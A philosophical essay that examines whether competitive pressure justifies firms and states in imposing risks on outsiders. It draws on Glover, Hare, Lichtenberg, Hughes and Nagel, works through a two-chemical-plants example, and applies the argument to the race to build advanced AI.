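# Competitive necessity as a justification for imposing risk on others

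## What the claim says and the argument against it

Firms and governments sometimes endanger people who have no part in their rivalries. They admit that the activity is dangerous but say that competition leaves them no choice. A *competitive necessity claim* is the claim that an agent may impose a risk on others because a rival would otherwise gain, overtake it or do the same thing. Imposing a risk here means acting so that other people face a chance of harm they did not agree to. The dispute is mainly about *outsiders*, who face the danger but are neither competitors nor the members, owners or citizens of one. Most people would find this defence weak if a private person offered it, and the moral question is whether it is any better when a company or a state does.

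Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, gave a short version of the claim on 25 July 2002. He said that Britain could close down its defence industry if it wanted to, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will*, on the website Butterflies and Wheels, credits the remark to The Mirror and treats it as an example of a very common argument. In the remark, Blair argued that the buyers would get the arms anyway, not that the arms were harmless or that the buyers ought to have them.

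### Three forms of the claim

Blair's remark is a *replacement claim*, a claim that the same harm or risk would come about anyway through someone else. The best-known treatment of this kind of claim is a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the authorised Polish translation, starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist grants that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover is troubled by how far this defence stretches. Somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, so if the defence is good, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not cover.

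Glover also separates the scientist's defence, which depends on his prediction that a substitute will step in, from two similar defences that involve no such prediction. A man who gives nothing to famine relief may say that his money would be too little to matter, and a man who doesn't vote may say that one vote changes nothing.

That prediction depends on three conditions. First, there must be a substitute who is able and willing to act. Second, the substitute must act *because* the first agent holds back. If a rival will sell its own weapons regardless, the first seller's weapons may add to the total supplied to a war. Third, the two outcomes must be equally bad overall, and as Glover says, this does not follow just because someone else would do the job.

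A *worse-actor claim* is the stronger claim that a rival would do the same thing with worse results. Katja Grace (2023) writes in *Time* that some AI researchers worry that if they do not sprint ahead, "someone less responsible will". People often conflate this with the replacement claim. For example, Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that safety-minded AI developers say both that progress is inevitable and that they are the researchers best suited to build the technology safely.

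If a worse-actor claim is true, it is a better defence than replacement, because the agent's going ahead makes outsiders safer. But it requires more than replacement does, because the rival must really be more dangerous, and the agent's going ahead must keep the rival out or at least make it behave better. If a careful laboratory simply runs alongside a careless one, it only adds its own danger to the other's. Relying on competitors to make the comparison is also awkward, because both can truthfully say that the other would step in, but they cannot both be the safer one, even if each sincerely believes that it is.

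A *self-protection claim* is the claim that the agent would face ruin, conquest or domination if it held back. Elon Musk once made it for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of technology, quotes him as saying that they "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. The defence requires a rival who really is racing, a loss that would be ruinous and not just large, and some reason to think that haste would prevent it. It does not require the danger to outsiders to be inevitable.

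In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine these conditions for the proposal that a government, usually that of the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. They point out that if China is not planning to build AGI quickly, nobody else urgently needs to, and that losing would be much less frightening if AGI did not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everybody else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) address whether haste would help. They observe that at most one party can win such a race, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They add that the racers might lose control of the technology, in which case the winner has not protected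 itself either.

Even if all these facts hold, they do not fully establish the self-protection claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the view that a nation should race if racing is in its own interest from the view that it *morally* should. Under a cosmopolitan morality, which counts people everywhere equally, the moral view requires that this nation's victory be much better for the world. An agent with a great deal to lose has a strong reason to protect itself, but its losses alone do not settle whether it may do so at the expense of people outside the contest.

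In ordinary debate, people rarely say which form of the claim they mean. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that when several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, some opponents answered that Chinese companies would speed past American ones. This could mean that the dangerous systems will arrive anyway, that Chinese developers would take less care with them, or just that American companies would lose business. Evidence that Chinese developers are as careful as American ones would weaken the worse-actor version but not the other two.

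### Justification, excuse and explanation

"We had no choice" is ambiguous in another way. The speaker may mean that the act was permissible, or that it was wrong but forgivable, or may only be explaining how it happened.

In "A Plea for Excuses", the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) drew the classic distinction between justifying an act and excusing it. In his account, when we justify an act we accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, whereas when we excuse it we admit that it was bad but accept only part of the responsibility, or none. For example, saying you dropped a tea-tray because an emotional storm was about to break out (presumably to head it off with the crash) is a justification, while saying you dropped it because there was a wasp is an excuse.

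The legal philosopher John Gardner explains the difference between justification and excuse in terms of reasons. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, he says that to justify an act is to claim that the reasons against it did not defeat all the reasons for it, and that one acted on some of those undefeated reasons. If a firm hurries a dangerous product to market for the money, it may learn afterwards that its rival's product would have been worse. That is a reason in favour of what the firm did, but the firm did not act on it, so on Gardner's account the firm cannot claim it as a justification. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, remarks on how hard it has been to agree on what the difference between justification and excuse is. A rough version is enough for the argument about competitive necessity: a justification is a reason that makes an act permissible, while an excuse is a reason for blaming the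 agent less, or not at all, for an act that remains wrong.

Merely explaining an act neither makes it right nor reduces the agent's blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that favour an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge them, from the reasons that moved the agent, which may be poor. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift for a ship and proposes to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If the driver went ahead, his annoyance at the delay would explain why, but it would not make the jump right, and few people would blame him any less.

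Competitive pressure explains much dangerous behaviour. Häggström lists "someone else will" and the wish to get there before other companies among the likely motives of AI developers, but warns that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. Pressure does sometimes excuse. Butterflies and Wheels allows some sympathy for people in repressive regimes who had to commit atrocities or die, but insists that the threat mitigates the wrong without making it right. A company facing a bad year is under far less pressure. An excuse is also of little use to someone who is still deciding what to do. A board of directors cannot reasonably approve a project on the ground that it will be wrong but the board will deserve little blame, and outsiders can object to a wrong and try to stop it even if the people committing it are blameless. The competitive necessity claim can therefore give permission only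 if it is a claim of justification, and the argument against it treats it as one.

### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. An individual may not impose a grave risk on outsiders merely because a rival would otherwise gain or do the same.
2. What justifies an act for one agent justifies it for any agent who is relevantly alike.
3. Being a group is not in itself a relevant difference.
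4. So a firm or state may not impose a grave risk on outsiders merely because a rival would otherwise gain or do the same.

Suppose that rivalry did justify a firm in imposing the risk. Now take an individual in the same position, with the same rival and the same outsiders at risk. If being a group makes no difference in itself (step 3), the individual is relevantly like the firm, so rivalry must justify him too (step 2). But that contradicts step 1. Rivalry therefore does not justify the firm in imposing the risk, at least if the firm does not differ from the individual in some other way that matters.

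Most of the support for step 1 comes from cases. Häggström's taxi driver has no competitor, but the case can be changed so that a second driver behind him will certainly jump the gap and take the next fare on the other side. Hardly anyone would say that the first driver may then jump with unwilling passengers in the back. Butterflies and Wheels uses a case in which a group of young men come upon a solitary old person and decide that one of them will rob him. Another would do it if the robber stood aside, but the robber is still to blame. The former OpenAI researcher William Saunders proposes a similar rule for people who work on advanced AI, under which they would take no action that imposes significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. His rule leaves room for a worse-actor claim that somebody has proved, but not for the mere assertion that "they would have got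 ahead of us".

Not everyone accepts step 1, even for individuals. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, have trouble with it, and Glover admits that they would find the scientist's defence very hard to challenge. A course summary of his paper, Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), gives his position as that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong, though acts that seem to make none often have effects that people overlook. Butterflies and Wheels replies that for a consequentialist an act with a bad consequence is wrong, whatever others would have done. But a consequentialist ordinarily compares an act with the alternatives, and if the old man loses his wallet either way, the outcomes may be equally bad. In that case the theory doesn't explain why we blame the robber, and our blame is evidence either against consequentialism or of some overlooked difference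 between the two outcomes.

Philosophers call the requirement in step 2 universalisability. Step 3 means only that an act forbidden to one person does not become permissible merely because more people are doing it. Firms and states may still have powers or duties that no private person has. Häggström also moves from individual to firm when he compares his driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. He names three large differences between them. Nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, vastly more lives are at stake (as are vastly greater benefits, he grants), and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. He does not list the fact that OpenAI is a company and the driver is one person.

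A defender of competitive necessity must therefore reject one of the first three steps or show that the facts of the case differ from those the argument assumes. The word "merely" in step 1 makes the second reply possible. An agent whose action really does lower the danger to outsiders is relying on more than a rival's gain, so the argument as it stands does not apply to him. A government may answer that the relevant difference between it and an individual is not size but the protection it owes its citizens, which no individual owes anyone. Someone who relies on the replacement claim has to reject step 1 itself, because step 1 rules out "a rival would do the same" as a justification.

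### The two plants

Suppose firms A and B each plan a chemical plant above a town of 10,000 people. The townspeople own no share in either firm, and nobody has asked for their consent. A plant built in haste has a 4% chance of killing everyone in the town, and taking a year longer to build it reduces that chance to 1%. Firm A wants to build in haste and cites competition from B as its reason.

A's director might say that if A does not build a hasty plant, B will, so the town will live below one either way. This is the replacement claim, and it is factually wrong if B intends to build regardless of what A does, because the town will then have two plants above it. She might instead say that A should build because B would be more careless. With these numbers, that could be a reason for A to build slowly and keep B out. It is a reason for A to build hastily only if B's plant would be more dangerous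 than A's hasty one. Otherwise, A would be replacing one hasty plant with another that is equally dangerous. Or she might say that B will open a year earlier, take all the customers and put A out of business. This is a self-protection claim, which concerns A's survival, not the town's.

The example can also be used to test step 3. If firm A is replaced by a single owner with the same plans, competitor and town below, the townspeople are in exactly as much danger as before. Anyone who thinks the firm is allowed to build in haste but the owner is not has to identify a difference between the two cases other than the danger to the town.

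## What universalisability requires

Step 2 of the argument requires universalisability, but two more demanding requirements have the same name. The three can lead to different conclusions about the same case, so a critic who appeals to universalisability has to say which one he means.

### Three requirements with one name

The least demanding requirement of universalisability is to judge like cases alike. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made this a foundation of his moral theory, and *Richard M Hare*, an account of his work, illustrates it with a broken promise. Suppose you think it wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not wrong for you to break the same promise to me in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed. Your reasoning then contains a mistake. The exact requirement is that if certain features of a situation, other than who the agent is, make an act permissible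 for one agent, they make it permissible for any agent whose situation has those features.

Immanuel Kant set a stricter test, which is that one should act only on a maxim, or general principle of action, that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. Lichtenberg, in *Precedent and Example in the International Arena*, notes that Kant meant this very strongly, since he thought the maxims of some acts cannot even be conceived as universal laws without contradiction. She doubts that such claims can succeed and adopts a weaker reading, under which an act is impermissible unless the agent is willing to accept everybody adopting his principle. The business ethicist Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, also uses a limited version, under which one should not reason in a certain way if endorsing other people's reasoning in that way would be inconsistent with one's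 own purposes. Hughes treats passing this test as necessary for a maxim to be moral, but not sufficient.

Marcus Singer looked at results instead, developing a careful form of the familiar question "What if everyone did that?" *The Generalization Argument Defended* sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that it counts against an act if the results of everyone's doing it would be disastrous. The second is that if not everyone ought to do an act, then no one ought to do it without adequate justification. Together they imply that nobody may do what would be disastrous if everyone did it, without adequate justification.

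Third, an agent must be able to accept his maxim from the position of the people it harms. Hare derived this requirement from the rule about like cases and the claim that anyone who sincerely says something ought to happen is prescribing it. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a general principle about creditors and debtors, and so to prescribing that C imprison him, which he is unlikely to be willing to do. Hare thought the argument works even if B owes nobody anything, because B must still prescribe his own imprisonment for the case in which he is in A's position.

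These requirements give different results in the example of the two chemical plants. Suppose that B will rush construction whatever A does, and that A's director adopts the maxim of rushing whenever a rival will. She can judge like cases alike by agreeing that B may do the same. In relation to B, she also passes Hughes's test, because her purpose is to keep A in business, and if both firms rush, they open at the same time and neither takes all the customers.

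Singer's version is harder for the director to satisfy. If the two plants fail independently of each other, two slow ones have about a 2% chance of killing everyone in the town, and two hasty ones have about a 7.8% chance, roughly four times as high. She therefore needs a justification beyond the maxim itself. Her case is weaker still from the residents' position. If B is rushing anyway, A's haste raises their risk from about 5% to about 7.8% and secures A's share of the customers.

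If B's plant would instead carry a 10% chance of disaster, and A can keep B out only by building in haste, the residents have a reason to accept A's hasty plant, because 4% is better than 10%. The rule about like cases requires only that the director would allow B to do the same if B were the safer firm. Singer's version gives no clear answer, because it depends on how the act is described. It would be just as bad as before if everyone built in haste, but it might be good if everyone did so only when nothing else would keep out a more dangerous plant.

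### Choosing the maxim

Lichtenberg remarks that the hard part of asking "What if everybody did that?" is working out what "that" refers to. Hare distinguished universal maxims from general ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks as his most important undisputed contribution to the subject. A maxim is *universal* if it refers to no individual, and *general* if it covers a wide class of acts or agents. "Always give true evidence" is less general than "Always tell the truth", but it is just as universal. So a competitor may legitimately offer a maxim that covers only certain kinds of rival or danger. It is hard to tell, though, when narrowing a maxim makes it more accurate and when it merely excuses the agent.

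Lichtenberg applies the universalisability requirement to preventive war. Writing after the American-led invasion of Iraq, she asks what principle the United States government could have been acting on and considers six, each narrower than the last.

1. *States may engage in wars of conquest.* This would justify Hitler's launching of the Second World War and Saddam Hussein's annexation of Kuwait. Lichtenberg thinks it clearly was not the American principle.
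2. *States may wage preventive war on those who might attack them.* During the Cold War this would have allowed either superpower to strike first, and it would allow India and Pakistan to do so now. Almost any adversary "might" attack, given a long enough period. The principle also makes states more dangerous to each other, because it permits each to attack the other in advance.
3. *States may wage preventive war on states that have weapons of mass destruction.* The United States has more nuclear weapons than anyone else, on Lichtenberg's account, so this would license an attack on the United States.
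4. *States may wage preventive war on rogue states that have such weapons.* A rogue state, on the best definition she can find, disregards international law and launches aggressive attacks. But a country that conquers regimes it dislikes begins to fit that description itself. Somebody also has to decide who is a rogue. A body such as the United Nations could do it, but American interventionists did not want a worldwide vote on the matter.
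5. *Superpowers may decide which regimes are rogues and remove them.* There happened to be only one superpower, but the principle would apply to any other, and it would still hold if the United States lost that position. Lichtenberg is confident that Americans would then find it no more acceptable than other countries do.
6. *The United States may decide which regimes are rogues and remove them.* With a country's name in it, this is no longer a principle.

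Only the sixth principle breaks the rule that like cases be treated alike. A sufficiently warlike government could consistently accept any of the first five and agree that its enemies were entitled to strike it first. Those five fail because the United States would not accept them if other states acted on them, or if it became one of the weaker states. Lichtenberg calls the whole exercise a matter of "consistency", but it depends mostly on whether a state is willing to accept the principle in such cases, which is a stronger demand. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, made a related, prudential point in August 2002, writing that it was not in the American interest to make pre-emption a principle available to every nation.

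She also does not think that naming a country settles the matter by itself. Someone who holds the sixth view may reply that universalisability applies to individuals and not to states. That would be a reply to step 3 of the argument, not step 2.

### A series for racing

The same exercise can start from the broadest form of the competitive necessity claim, that anyone may impose a risk on outsiders that a rival would otherwise impose. If A and B are rivals, A may build in haste because B would, and B may because A would, so the principle permits both to do so, however great the danger. People often answer "What if everybody did that?" by saying that not everybody will. Lichtenberg's example is someone who picks flowers in a public garden, confident that most visitors will leave them alone. A competitor cannot give this answer, because he justifies his conduct by claiming that the others *will*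 do it. He would also have to accept that other pairs of rivals may endanger his own family on the same ground.

He could narrow the principle to *anyone may impose a risk if he would otherwise lose the contest*. This excludes firms that are comfortably ahead, but it gives the strongest claim to whoever is furthest behind. A firm desperate to catch up may well be the one that outsiders least want imposing risks on them, so for them the narrower principle is hardly an improvement.

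The principle could be restricted further, so that *anyone may impose a risk if he would otherwise be ruined*. This excludes a firm that would merely have a bad year, but several firms can face ruin at once, and the principle would also let a single owner endanger a town to avoid bankruptcy. Hughes denies that the threat of ruin entitles a business even to break the law, which is a milder matter. He imagines firms that all sell identical widgets at the market price. One of them stops paying a tax that costs more than any firm's profit margin, and cuts its price. The honest firms cannot match that price and survive while paying the tax, but Hughes argues that they must let their businesses fail rather than evade it. He makes an exception for people who would not survive without their only possible livelihood, such as domestic workers on a bare subsistence wage, but a company's failure does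 not normally kill anyone.

The most promising restriction is that *anyone may impose a risk if he is more careful than the rival he keeps out*. Two rivals cannot each be more careful than the other, so this principle, unlike the earlier ones, does not permit both to go ahead, unless sincerely believing that one is more careful is enough. Somebody has to judge who is more careful, which is the difficulty Lichtenberg found with rogue states. Outsiders might accept the principle if the firm must really be more careful, but they would want someone other than the firm to judge.

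A counterpart to the superpower principle is that *the leader in a field may impose risks that others may not*. The current leader may like this principle, but to hold it honestly, the leader would have to go on accepting it after a rival had taken the lead. Competitors who say they dare not fall behind imply that they would not accept it then.

The remaining claim is *we may, because we are careful*. If the firm may act because it is careful, every equally careful firm has the same permission. If it may act because it is *this* firm, the claim is singular, as Lichtenberg's sixth principle was. A careful firm that uses the claim to defend haste faces a further problem. Firm A may have an excellent safety record, but its hasty plant still has a 4% chance of killing the town, and that figure already accounts for any safety gained from the firm's care.

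Lichtenberg eventually finds a principle that comes close to passing. It allows military intervention against severe and widespread violations of human rights when the intervening state has very good reason to believe that the benefits will outweigh the costs. She stresses that this condition is objective, so the state must actually have such a reason, whatever its motives. A similar principle for racing would be that anyone may impose a risk on outsiders if he has very good reason to believe that they will be in less danger than if he held back. Every competitor could act on this principle without, on the available evidence, making things worse for outsiders, and outsiders could accept it. But the competitor's losses are no longer part of the principle, so a firm that relies on it has to produce evidence about the danger to the town rather than about its own market share.

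### Maxims that fit only one agent

An evasive competitor could exempt his own firm without naming it. He could say that *any firm founded in a certain year, with exactly 412 employees and a site on a particular kind of hill, may build in haste*. This maxim is universal in Hare's sense because it refers to no individual, yet only one firm fits it.

Hughes has a good answer to the objection that a firm can write its maxim so narrowly that it fits no other firm. A maxim has to present the agent's reasoning accurately, and if it calls for an act in some circumstances but not others, it has to indicate a rationale for the distinction. No director builds in haste because the firm has 412 employees, and that number has no bearing on whether the firm may endanger a town, so it doesn't belong in the maxim. Hare's imagined change of places gives a second answer. Even if only one firm fits the description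 today, its director has to consider the case in which another firm fits it and she lives below the plant, and she probably wouldn't accept the maxim then.

Both answers rely on the moral judgement that the number of employees is irrelevant and the danger to the town relevant, so universalisability is not a purely formal test. Lichtenberg concedes that we may despair of finding objective criteria of relevance, and proposes as a substitute that a person must be willing to let everyone act on the principle. This requires good faith, she says, and a competitor who lacks it can claim to be willing when he isn't.

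Some tailored maxims should pass the universalisability test. If one company had the only method of shutting down a dangerous machine, a maxim for "whoever has the only method" would at present fit that company alone, but would not be suspect for that reason. The same is true when a government cites its duty to protect its citizens, whether or not that duty is a good enough justification. The fact that a maxim fits only one agent is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but does not refute it.

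### The competitor who accepts the consequences

A different kind of competitor sincerely says that her firm may race, that every rival may race too, and that she would not complain if one of them won. She gives up very little by saying so, because she expects her rivals to race whatever she says, and the additional danger falls mainly on the town. Her view fully satisfies the rule about like cases, so consistency alone gives her no reason to change it.

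She may go further and accept her maxim from the residents' position. Perhaps she thinks that new chemicals, scientific progress, or her country's greatness matter so much that she would gladly live under the plant herself. Hare used the word *fanatic* for someone so devoted to an impersonal ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it. An example is a creditor who believes that debtors deserve a hard time and would go to prison for the principle if he fell into debt. The main example in Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) was a fanatical fascist. At that stage Hare admitted that a true fanatic could escape his argument.

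Hare later tried to close the gap by arguing that when we prescribe for every position, we must weigh the preferences of everyone in those positions impartially, by how strong and how widespread they are. An ideal then counts as one more preference. A fanatic who lets his ideal override other people's stronger or more common desires is a kind of egoist, because he gives himself special treatment. In the case of the plants, the director's enthusiasm for progress is one preference to be weighed against 10,000 people's desire to stay alive.

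The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people were sceptical of the argument, finding it implausible that merely using the word "ought" could commit a speaker to a particular moral theory, let alone to a form of utilitarianism that requires maximising the satisfaction of preferences. Part of the difficulty is that the argument requires us to treat "I might have been Napoleon" as a real possibility, and to take on Napoleon's wishes to some degree when we imagine it.

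Even if the argument works, it may protect the residents less than it seems to. A hasty plant kills 300 more people on average than a slow one (an extra 3% chance of killing 10,000). But if all preferences count, so do those of customers who would like the chemicals a year earlier, and if there were enough of them and they wanted the chemicals badly enough, the total could favour haste. Hare's revised theory stops one fanatic from overriding everyone else, but it does not give the people in danger a veto. Anyone who thinks those people should have a veto needs a separate argument about what we may do to people without their agreement.

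### Whether the test would forbid all competition

A crude version of universalisability rules out every kind of rivalry, which is a good reason to doubt it. Only one runner can win a race and only one firm can have the largest market share, so nobody who wants to win can also want everyone else to win. The crude test would therefore make it wrong for a firm to try to make a better product. It would also make it wrong for firm A to build a *slow* plant in the hope of outselling B, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with haste.

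The maxim "I will take the first place in line" seems to fail because I cannot endorse everyone else's taking the place I am trying to take. Hughes attributes this to the maxim's being incomplete, since it leaves out the conditions under which I would act. "I will take the first place in line no matter what" ought to fail, since it allows shoving people out of the way. "I will take the first place if no one has got there first" passes, and everyone can act on it even though only one person will end up at the front.

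In *Kantian Ethics in Competitive Contexts*, Hughes develops this into a general defence of competition. Competition is permissible as long as competitors accept ethical limits on how they compete, and also value something besides winning, such as the activity itself or its contribution to efficient production. The philosopher Joseph Heath believes that Kant's theory is incompatible with important forms of competition, and prefers an approach that tolerates some departures from everyday morality for the sake of economic efficiency. In the abstract of a later talk, *Is Competition Inherently Sleazy?* (2024), Hughes replies that Kantian ethics permits some competitive strategies that Heath's approach forbids, and that there is nothing regrettable about using a strategy that Kantian ethics permits.

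The part of Hughes's account most useful for racing concerns how a firm may respond when a rival breaks the rules. He holds that when rivals violate norms that protect third parties, a business typically may not do the same. If a competitor uses deceptive advertising, a firm may not protect its position by deceiving customers too. But if a competitor's hackers are breaking into its computers, it may leave false information for them to find. The firm uses deception to defend its business in both cases, but the customers are third parties, while the hackers are attacking it. A hasty plant resembles the deceptive advertising, because A would be defending itself against B at the expense of people who have done nothing to A.

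Hughes qualifies his claim with the word "typically", and his argument about law is limited in scope. The argument relies on every business's commitment to the security of its own property. A firm that evades a tax because its rivals do could not object if members of the public, reasoning in the same way, shoplifted from it. Hughes applies the argument to laws against air pollution, since they give the public a right to clean air. He doesn't extend it to laws against possessing dangerous objects, and he allows that fairness or self-preservation may sometimes justify breaking other kinds of law under competitive pressure. So his account would condemn a firm that unlawfully poisoned the town's air to keep up with a rival, but it would take a further argument to condemn a firm for creating a small chance of a large explosion.

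### What consistency settles by itself

Step 2 needs only one of the three requirements, that like cases be judged alike, and this requirement is very hard to reject. By itself it rules out a permission that belongs to one named firm or country. It also rules out a common complaint, in which a competitor defends its own haste by pointing to a rival's and then condemns the rival for haste in the same circumstances.

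If universalisability requires only consistency, it does not determine which way to resolve an inconsistency. Someone who has been treating an individual owner and a firm differently could forbid both to build in haste or permit both. The argument needs step 1, the judgement that the individual may not do it, to rule out permitting both. Stronger requirements can support that judgement, but a competitor could dispute that he must be willing for everyone to act as he does, or that his maxim must be acceptable to the people in danger.

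A contributor to the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers describes generalising arguments as moves in a moral dialogue that call for a response but are not conclusive. If someone asks an airport guard who searches one traveller's luggage whether all guards may do the same, she can say yes and explain why. She can also reject a proposed generalisation as irrelevant to her case. A firm or government has the same two options when a critic compares it with a private person. If it rejects the comparison, it has to name something other than size that it has and the private person lacks.

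## Whether firms and states are exempt from individual morality

A defender of competitive necessity can accept the argument's first two steps, that a private owner may not rush a dangerous plant and that we must judge like cases alike, but reject the third, that a company or a government is a like case. On this view, the rules for private persons do not bind companies or governments.

### Nagel on public and private morality

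The philosopher Thomas Nagel began *Ruthlessness in Public Life* with the odd fact that people seem to hold an official personally responsible for taking bribes, but not for what he does in the course of his duties. Nagel thought American policy in the Vietnam War was criminal. Yet some of the men responsible for it went on to head the World Bank and the Ford Foundation, and few old anti-war demonstrators would have felt more than mildly uncomfortable about meeting them. By contrast, Nagel remarked, Spiro Agnew, the vice-president who resigned over a corruption scandal, would never head the Ford Foundation.

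Nagel asked whether public morality is *derivable* from private morality, meaning that everything special about it follows from applying the principles that govern private individuals to the circumstances of public office. If it isn't, officials may sometimes be permitted to do things that private morality cannot account for. Even if it is, officials might be under less strict rules than private individuals, because some private duties might lapse when the conditions for them disappear.

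His answer has two parts, the first of which concerns obligations. Someone who takes an office accepts a duty to serve a particular function, and often a particular group, which limits the claims everyone else can make on her. Friends and parents have duties of the same kind. Nobody has unlimited time, power or energy, so it is reasonable to let people commit some of theirs to those close to them or to a country. A defence secretary may therefore use the powers of her office mainly for her own country's benefit.

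But this affects only whom she should help. Nagel denied that it also relaxes the prohibitions on harming other people. A hit man who joins the Mafia does not acquire a duty to murder gamblers who can't pay their debts, and a soldier who joins the army is not obliged to obey every order. Even parents can't commit themselves to serving their children's interests with no regard for anyone else's.

The second part addresses what obligations do not explain. In Nagel's view, morality is concerned both with what will happen and with what one is doing. In private life, the balance between these concerns is that we must not harm or interfere with others but are mostly free to live as we like, without constantly promoting the general good. Institutions have no private lives to protect, serve large numbers of people, and divide decisions among many officials. When we apply the same two concerns to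 them, results therefore count for more, some restrictions on means become weaker, and the duty to treat people impartially becomes stricter.

Nagel's main example is taxation. Someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery if he takes the wallet of someone who earns $100,000 at gunpoint. But Nagel thought it legitimate for the government to withhold part of the richer person's salary, under threat of prison, and spend some of it on welfare payments to the poorer one. Conscription is a more extreme case. If hoodlums are robbing A and B, A may not force B to help fight them when B would rather hand over his money, but a state may sometimes conscript its citizens.

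Nagel concluded that public morality comes from the same source as private morality, rather than from private morality itself. That source gives different results when we apply it to institutions and to individuals. So we cannot always conclude that a state is forbidden to do something because every private person is.

That limits the argument against competitive necessity but does not refute step 3, which claims only that being a group is not *in itself* a relevant difference. A gang of robbers, for example, gains no right to tax anyone by being a group. Nagel gives institutions more latitude because they are impersonal, impartial and designed to serve large populations.

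Nagel's account also gives little support for endangering outsiders. An institution that gives more weight to results has to count the results for outsiders too. Nagel allowed states to favour their own populations, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". He also held that an official may concentrate on results because other parts of the system set limits. A legislature, for example, has wide powers partly because courts protect individual rights against it. Foreigners endangered by a weapons programme usually have no such protection from the government running it, so its officials lack this justification for concentrating on results.

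Firms have an even weaker claim to exemption than states. Nagel wrote mainly about states, though he thought much of what he said applied to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements. The extra latitude depends on having an impartial public purpose, which a company that exists to make money for its owners does not have.

Nagel insisted that public morality applies to the people who hold office. An official asked by the state to take part in a judicial murder or an unjust war of aggression must refuse. The defects of an institution may partly excuse the people in it, but the excuse becomes less plausible the more powerful and independent they are. It is therefore a very weak excuse for a head of government or a chief executive.

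### Whether morality applies to states at all

Some people argue that a state cannot have duties because it has no mind, which Lichtenberg calls the anthropomorphism argument. She replies that this argument would also prevent us from holding companies and agencies responsible, which we do all the time in morality and in law. We can identify the conduct of a state or company with that of particular people, usually its leaders and executives and those under them who make and carry out decisions. It may be hard to list everyone responsible, but it's easy to name some of them. She does not need to claim that a state is something more than these people, because their joint agency is enough.

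The objection would not help a competitor much even if it worked. A thing that cannot have moral duties presumably cannot have moral permissions either. Someone who says that morality does not apply to states can explain why a state endangered a foreign city, but can't say that it was *justified* in doing so.

Political realism, the tradition that puts power and national interest at the centre of politics, is often taken to exempt states from morality altogether. Lichtenberg distinguishes the claim that states are exempt from the claim that they *do not* act on moral considerations, which realists and their critics tend to conflate. She grants that there is much truth in the second claim, but some individuals also act mainly from self-interest, and we don't excuse them from morality for that reason.

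The other realist claim is that states *ought not* to act on moral considerations. Lichtenberg observes that this looks odd if we then judge states by the considerations we have told them to ignore. If the two cannot be combined, she would give up the realist claim, because the conduct of states is continually judged by governments, by individuals and under international law. Her reply is less decisive here, because a realist could say that judging states is widespread but mistaken, or that leaders who think about morality tend to behave worse than those who think about interests. The second answer, however, concedes that moral standards apply to what leaders do, because it depends on judging how well they behave.

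### Self-preservation without a common power

Thomas Hobbes gave realists a better argument. He argues in *Leviathan*, in a passage discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, that the laws of nature always bind us to wish that people would follow them, but not always to follow them ourselves. Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Hobbes thought sovereigns are in this position with one another because no power stands over them all. A realist can conclude that a state need not restrain itself among rivals who show no restraint.

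But Hobbes applied the argument to individuals first. Any exemption it gives states would also apply to a person in the same circumstances, so it is an objection to step 1. Hobbes even noted one way in which states need the argument less: sovereigns who are constantly ready for war still protect their subjects' industry, and so avoid the misery of isolated individuals with no government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument also makes most sense for obligations that depend on agreement, such as keeping promises, which may lose their point if hardly anyone else meets them. Many moral duties still hold when others violate them. If firm B poisons the town's water, the townspeople still have a claim against being poisoned by firm A, because they are not the ones who would prey on A if it behaved well.

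### The statesman's duty to national survival

The American realist Hans Morgenthau offered a moral argument that distinguishes states from individuals in *Politics Among Nations* (1978). He wrote that an individual may say for himself "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but a state has no right to say so in the name of the people in its care. A person may sacrifice himself for a principle such as liberty, but a government that sacrificed its citizens for the same principle would be giving away something that didn't belong to it. Morgenthau therefore considered prudence, or weighing the consequences of political action, the supreme virtue in politics, and held that such action is itself inspired by "the moral principle of national survival".

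This does not place states beyond morality. Morgenthau held that nations are subject to the moral law, and that both individuals and states must judge political action by universal principles. He distinguishes risking one's own life from risking the lives of people who depend on one. That difference is important, but private persons must respect it too. For example, a father's willingness to go hungry for his beliefs does not entitle him to starve his children for them.

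Morgenthau's contrast shows that a government has less freedom than an individual to give up its own side's interests, but not that it has more freedom to endanger other people. To show that, he would also need the premise that a duty to protect one group overrides everyone else's claims, and Nagel denied that anyone could have that kind of unlimited obligation.

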